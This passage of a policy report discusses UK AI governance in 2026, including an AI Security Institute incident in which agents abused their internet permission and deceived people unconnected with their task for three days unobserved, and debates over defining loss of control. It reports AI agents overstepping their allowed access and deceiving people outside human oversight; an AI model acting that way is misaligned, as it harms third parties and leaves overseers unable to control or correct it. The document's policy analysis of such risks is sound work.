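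Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the popular word "rogue" for this behaviour. AISI was more careful, and stressed that no model had escaped from its sandbox. The agents already had permission to use the internet and abused it.

### Whether it was a loss of control

In its post, AISI wrote of "risks around autonomy and deception" but did not call the incident a loss of control. Whether it was one depends on the definition used.

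| Definition | Does the incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No. Staff could stop the agents, and did so within an hour of the alert |
| RAND: oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | In part. Oversight failed, but AISI found no real-world harm |
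| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control*: developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system | Arguably. Staff had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behaviour |
| AISI's May 2025 agenda, on Autonomous Systems: harmful action without meaningful human oversight | Yes, if an attempt to do harm counts |

Under the strictest definition, the incident was not a loss of control. The models were running on the institute's own machines, none had copied itself anywhere else, and staff easily turned them off once they looked. But for three days nobody at the institute knew what the agents were doing, so in the everyday sense nobody was controlling them.

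The incident fits the institute's own description of its work much better. This is useful because it means the Autonomous Systems domain covers events that have happened as well as a catastrophe that has not. The incident also shows a problem with Narayan's March reply, which referred to models behaving in unintended ways that could lead to loss of control. Models did behave in unintended ways in July. If an MP had asked in August whether Britain had experienced a loss of control, either "yes" or "no" could have been truthful, because the department's answer to Parliament did not make clear whether such behaviour counted.

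The incident shows that a model pursuing an ordinary task can deceive people unconnected with that task, even without being told to deceive. This had been one of the weaker parts of the argument for taking loss of control seriously. The incident does not show that the agents wanted to avoid oversight for its own sake. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and described the evidence as mixed.

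As a wider lesson for policy, AISI wrote that harm may come both from people misusing public models and from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a laboratory or another privileged setting. Kyle's four texts of February 2025 had covered misuse in detail but barely touched on the danger from such agents.

### The institute's place in law

In January 2025, the government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body. A year later, Tarassenko asked in the Lords for a consultation on this and on requiring companies by law to open their models for testing. The minister would not speculate about legislation.

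Narayan was more definite before the human rights committee in February. He said that the institute's access to models before release was "unparalleled globally" and that he had "seen no reason" to think its design needed reform, though he would keep the question under review. In effect, he had set aside the 2025 promise on the grounds that voluntary access was working.

He also told Onwurah that he had not seen any single analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. The government had committed to legislating where evidence showed serious gaps, but nobody had searched for them comprehensively. Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that three regulators had told the committee they had no power to approve or forbid a new AI product. Narayan agreed that much of the law applied only after release, and offered the institute's early testing as the remedy. Companies may decline that testing, so it is a weak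 substitute for the power to forbid a product.

In September the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. By then the case for relying on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily looked weaker. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story, Burnham agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security" but said it could also help keep people safer. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

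Anthropic's decision may not have been the only obstacle. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing such models. Narayan announced on 12 October that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), from the Emirates news agency WAM, attributed the resumption to work with developers and the US government.

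The episode undermines Narayan's February argument, but it also shows the limits of a British law. Such a law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it could not overrule the US government, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might launch elsewhere. The problem is worse for loss of control, because an accident could happen inside an American laboratory long before the model went on sale in Britain.

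Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, considered the institute highly effective but warned that its way of working depended on the companies' goodwill and that its access had been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in Parliament's House magazine, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

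In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further and asked for an AI bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from the institute, with power to pause dangerous training, block deployment and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

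A good argument for keeping the two bodies apart is that companies might be less candid with researchers who could also shut them down. The institute's findings would still have some force, because a regulator could act on a bad result.

The committee identified ten weaknesses. The first was the lack of definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds, which raises the March question in a more general form. Another was the lack of safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed. This irreversibility is close to the feature that separates loss of control from an ordinary failure in Bengio and colleagues' definition.

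### Loss of control in a bill

Ministers' own plans were smaller. In his October speech at Imperial College London, Narayan said the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital and culture department on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. RAND had identified containment as one of the gaps. Narayan also connected loss of control to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords and sets security rules for essential services such as energy and water.

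Reports of the speech differ on how firm the plans were. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that there would be amendments to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported only that the government was looking at how organisations might identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that a duty to report might apply to the operators of essential services, as the victims, and not to the AI companies.

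Her point matters more for loss of control than for hacking. A water company can report an attack on its systems but may not know that the attacker was an AI agent acting on its own. The developer is far more likely to know, and may be the only one who does if the agent never reaches anyone else's network. A bill would also need to define loss of control, which DSIT had not done in March, because companies cannot obey a duty to report something the law has not defined.

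### Office-holders, money and the prime minister's warning

Several of the people responsible for the remit had changed by November. Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now signed as the institute's directors, the post Adam Beaumont had held on an interim basis a year earlier. The main publisher of the October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was the Cabinet Office, a central department, rather than DSIT, although the institute's website still placed the institute within DSIT. Responsibility seems to have moved closer to the prime minister, but it is unclear whether anything formally changed.

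The October Budget also gave the institute an extra £120 million, nearly twice its £66 million annual budget, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP story in The Straits Times. AFP did not report any split of the money between risks. Biological threats also got a separate £100 million laboratory.

The clearest change in emphasis came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons committees. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave his central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Britain would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact",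 during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

Burnham relied on a letter he had asked the institute to publish, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). As quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were firmer about current safety techniques, writing that there was "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Kyle had described a catastrophe in Munich without giving test results, whereas the institute gave the prime minister a judgement about the trend and stated its uncertainty.

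Burnham's first proposed guardrail is that AI should act as people wish, and that people should be able to notice when it fails and intervene. Bengio and colleagues define control in much the same way. The guardrail is the closest any minister came in 2026 to answering the March question, but it describes control rather than its loss, and sets no threshold for how long or how badly control must fail before it counts as lost. It would still apply to the lender's staff who no longer check their system, because they could not tell when it was going wrong.

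Burnham asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This gives it a part in writing rules as well as testing models, a larger job than Kyle described in February 2025. The job is also awkward because Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV.

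The prime minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could refuse. His office did not mention a frontier AI bill in its announcement. It promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and described only one amendment, which would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.
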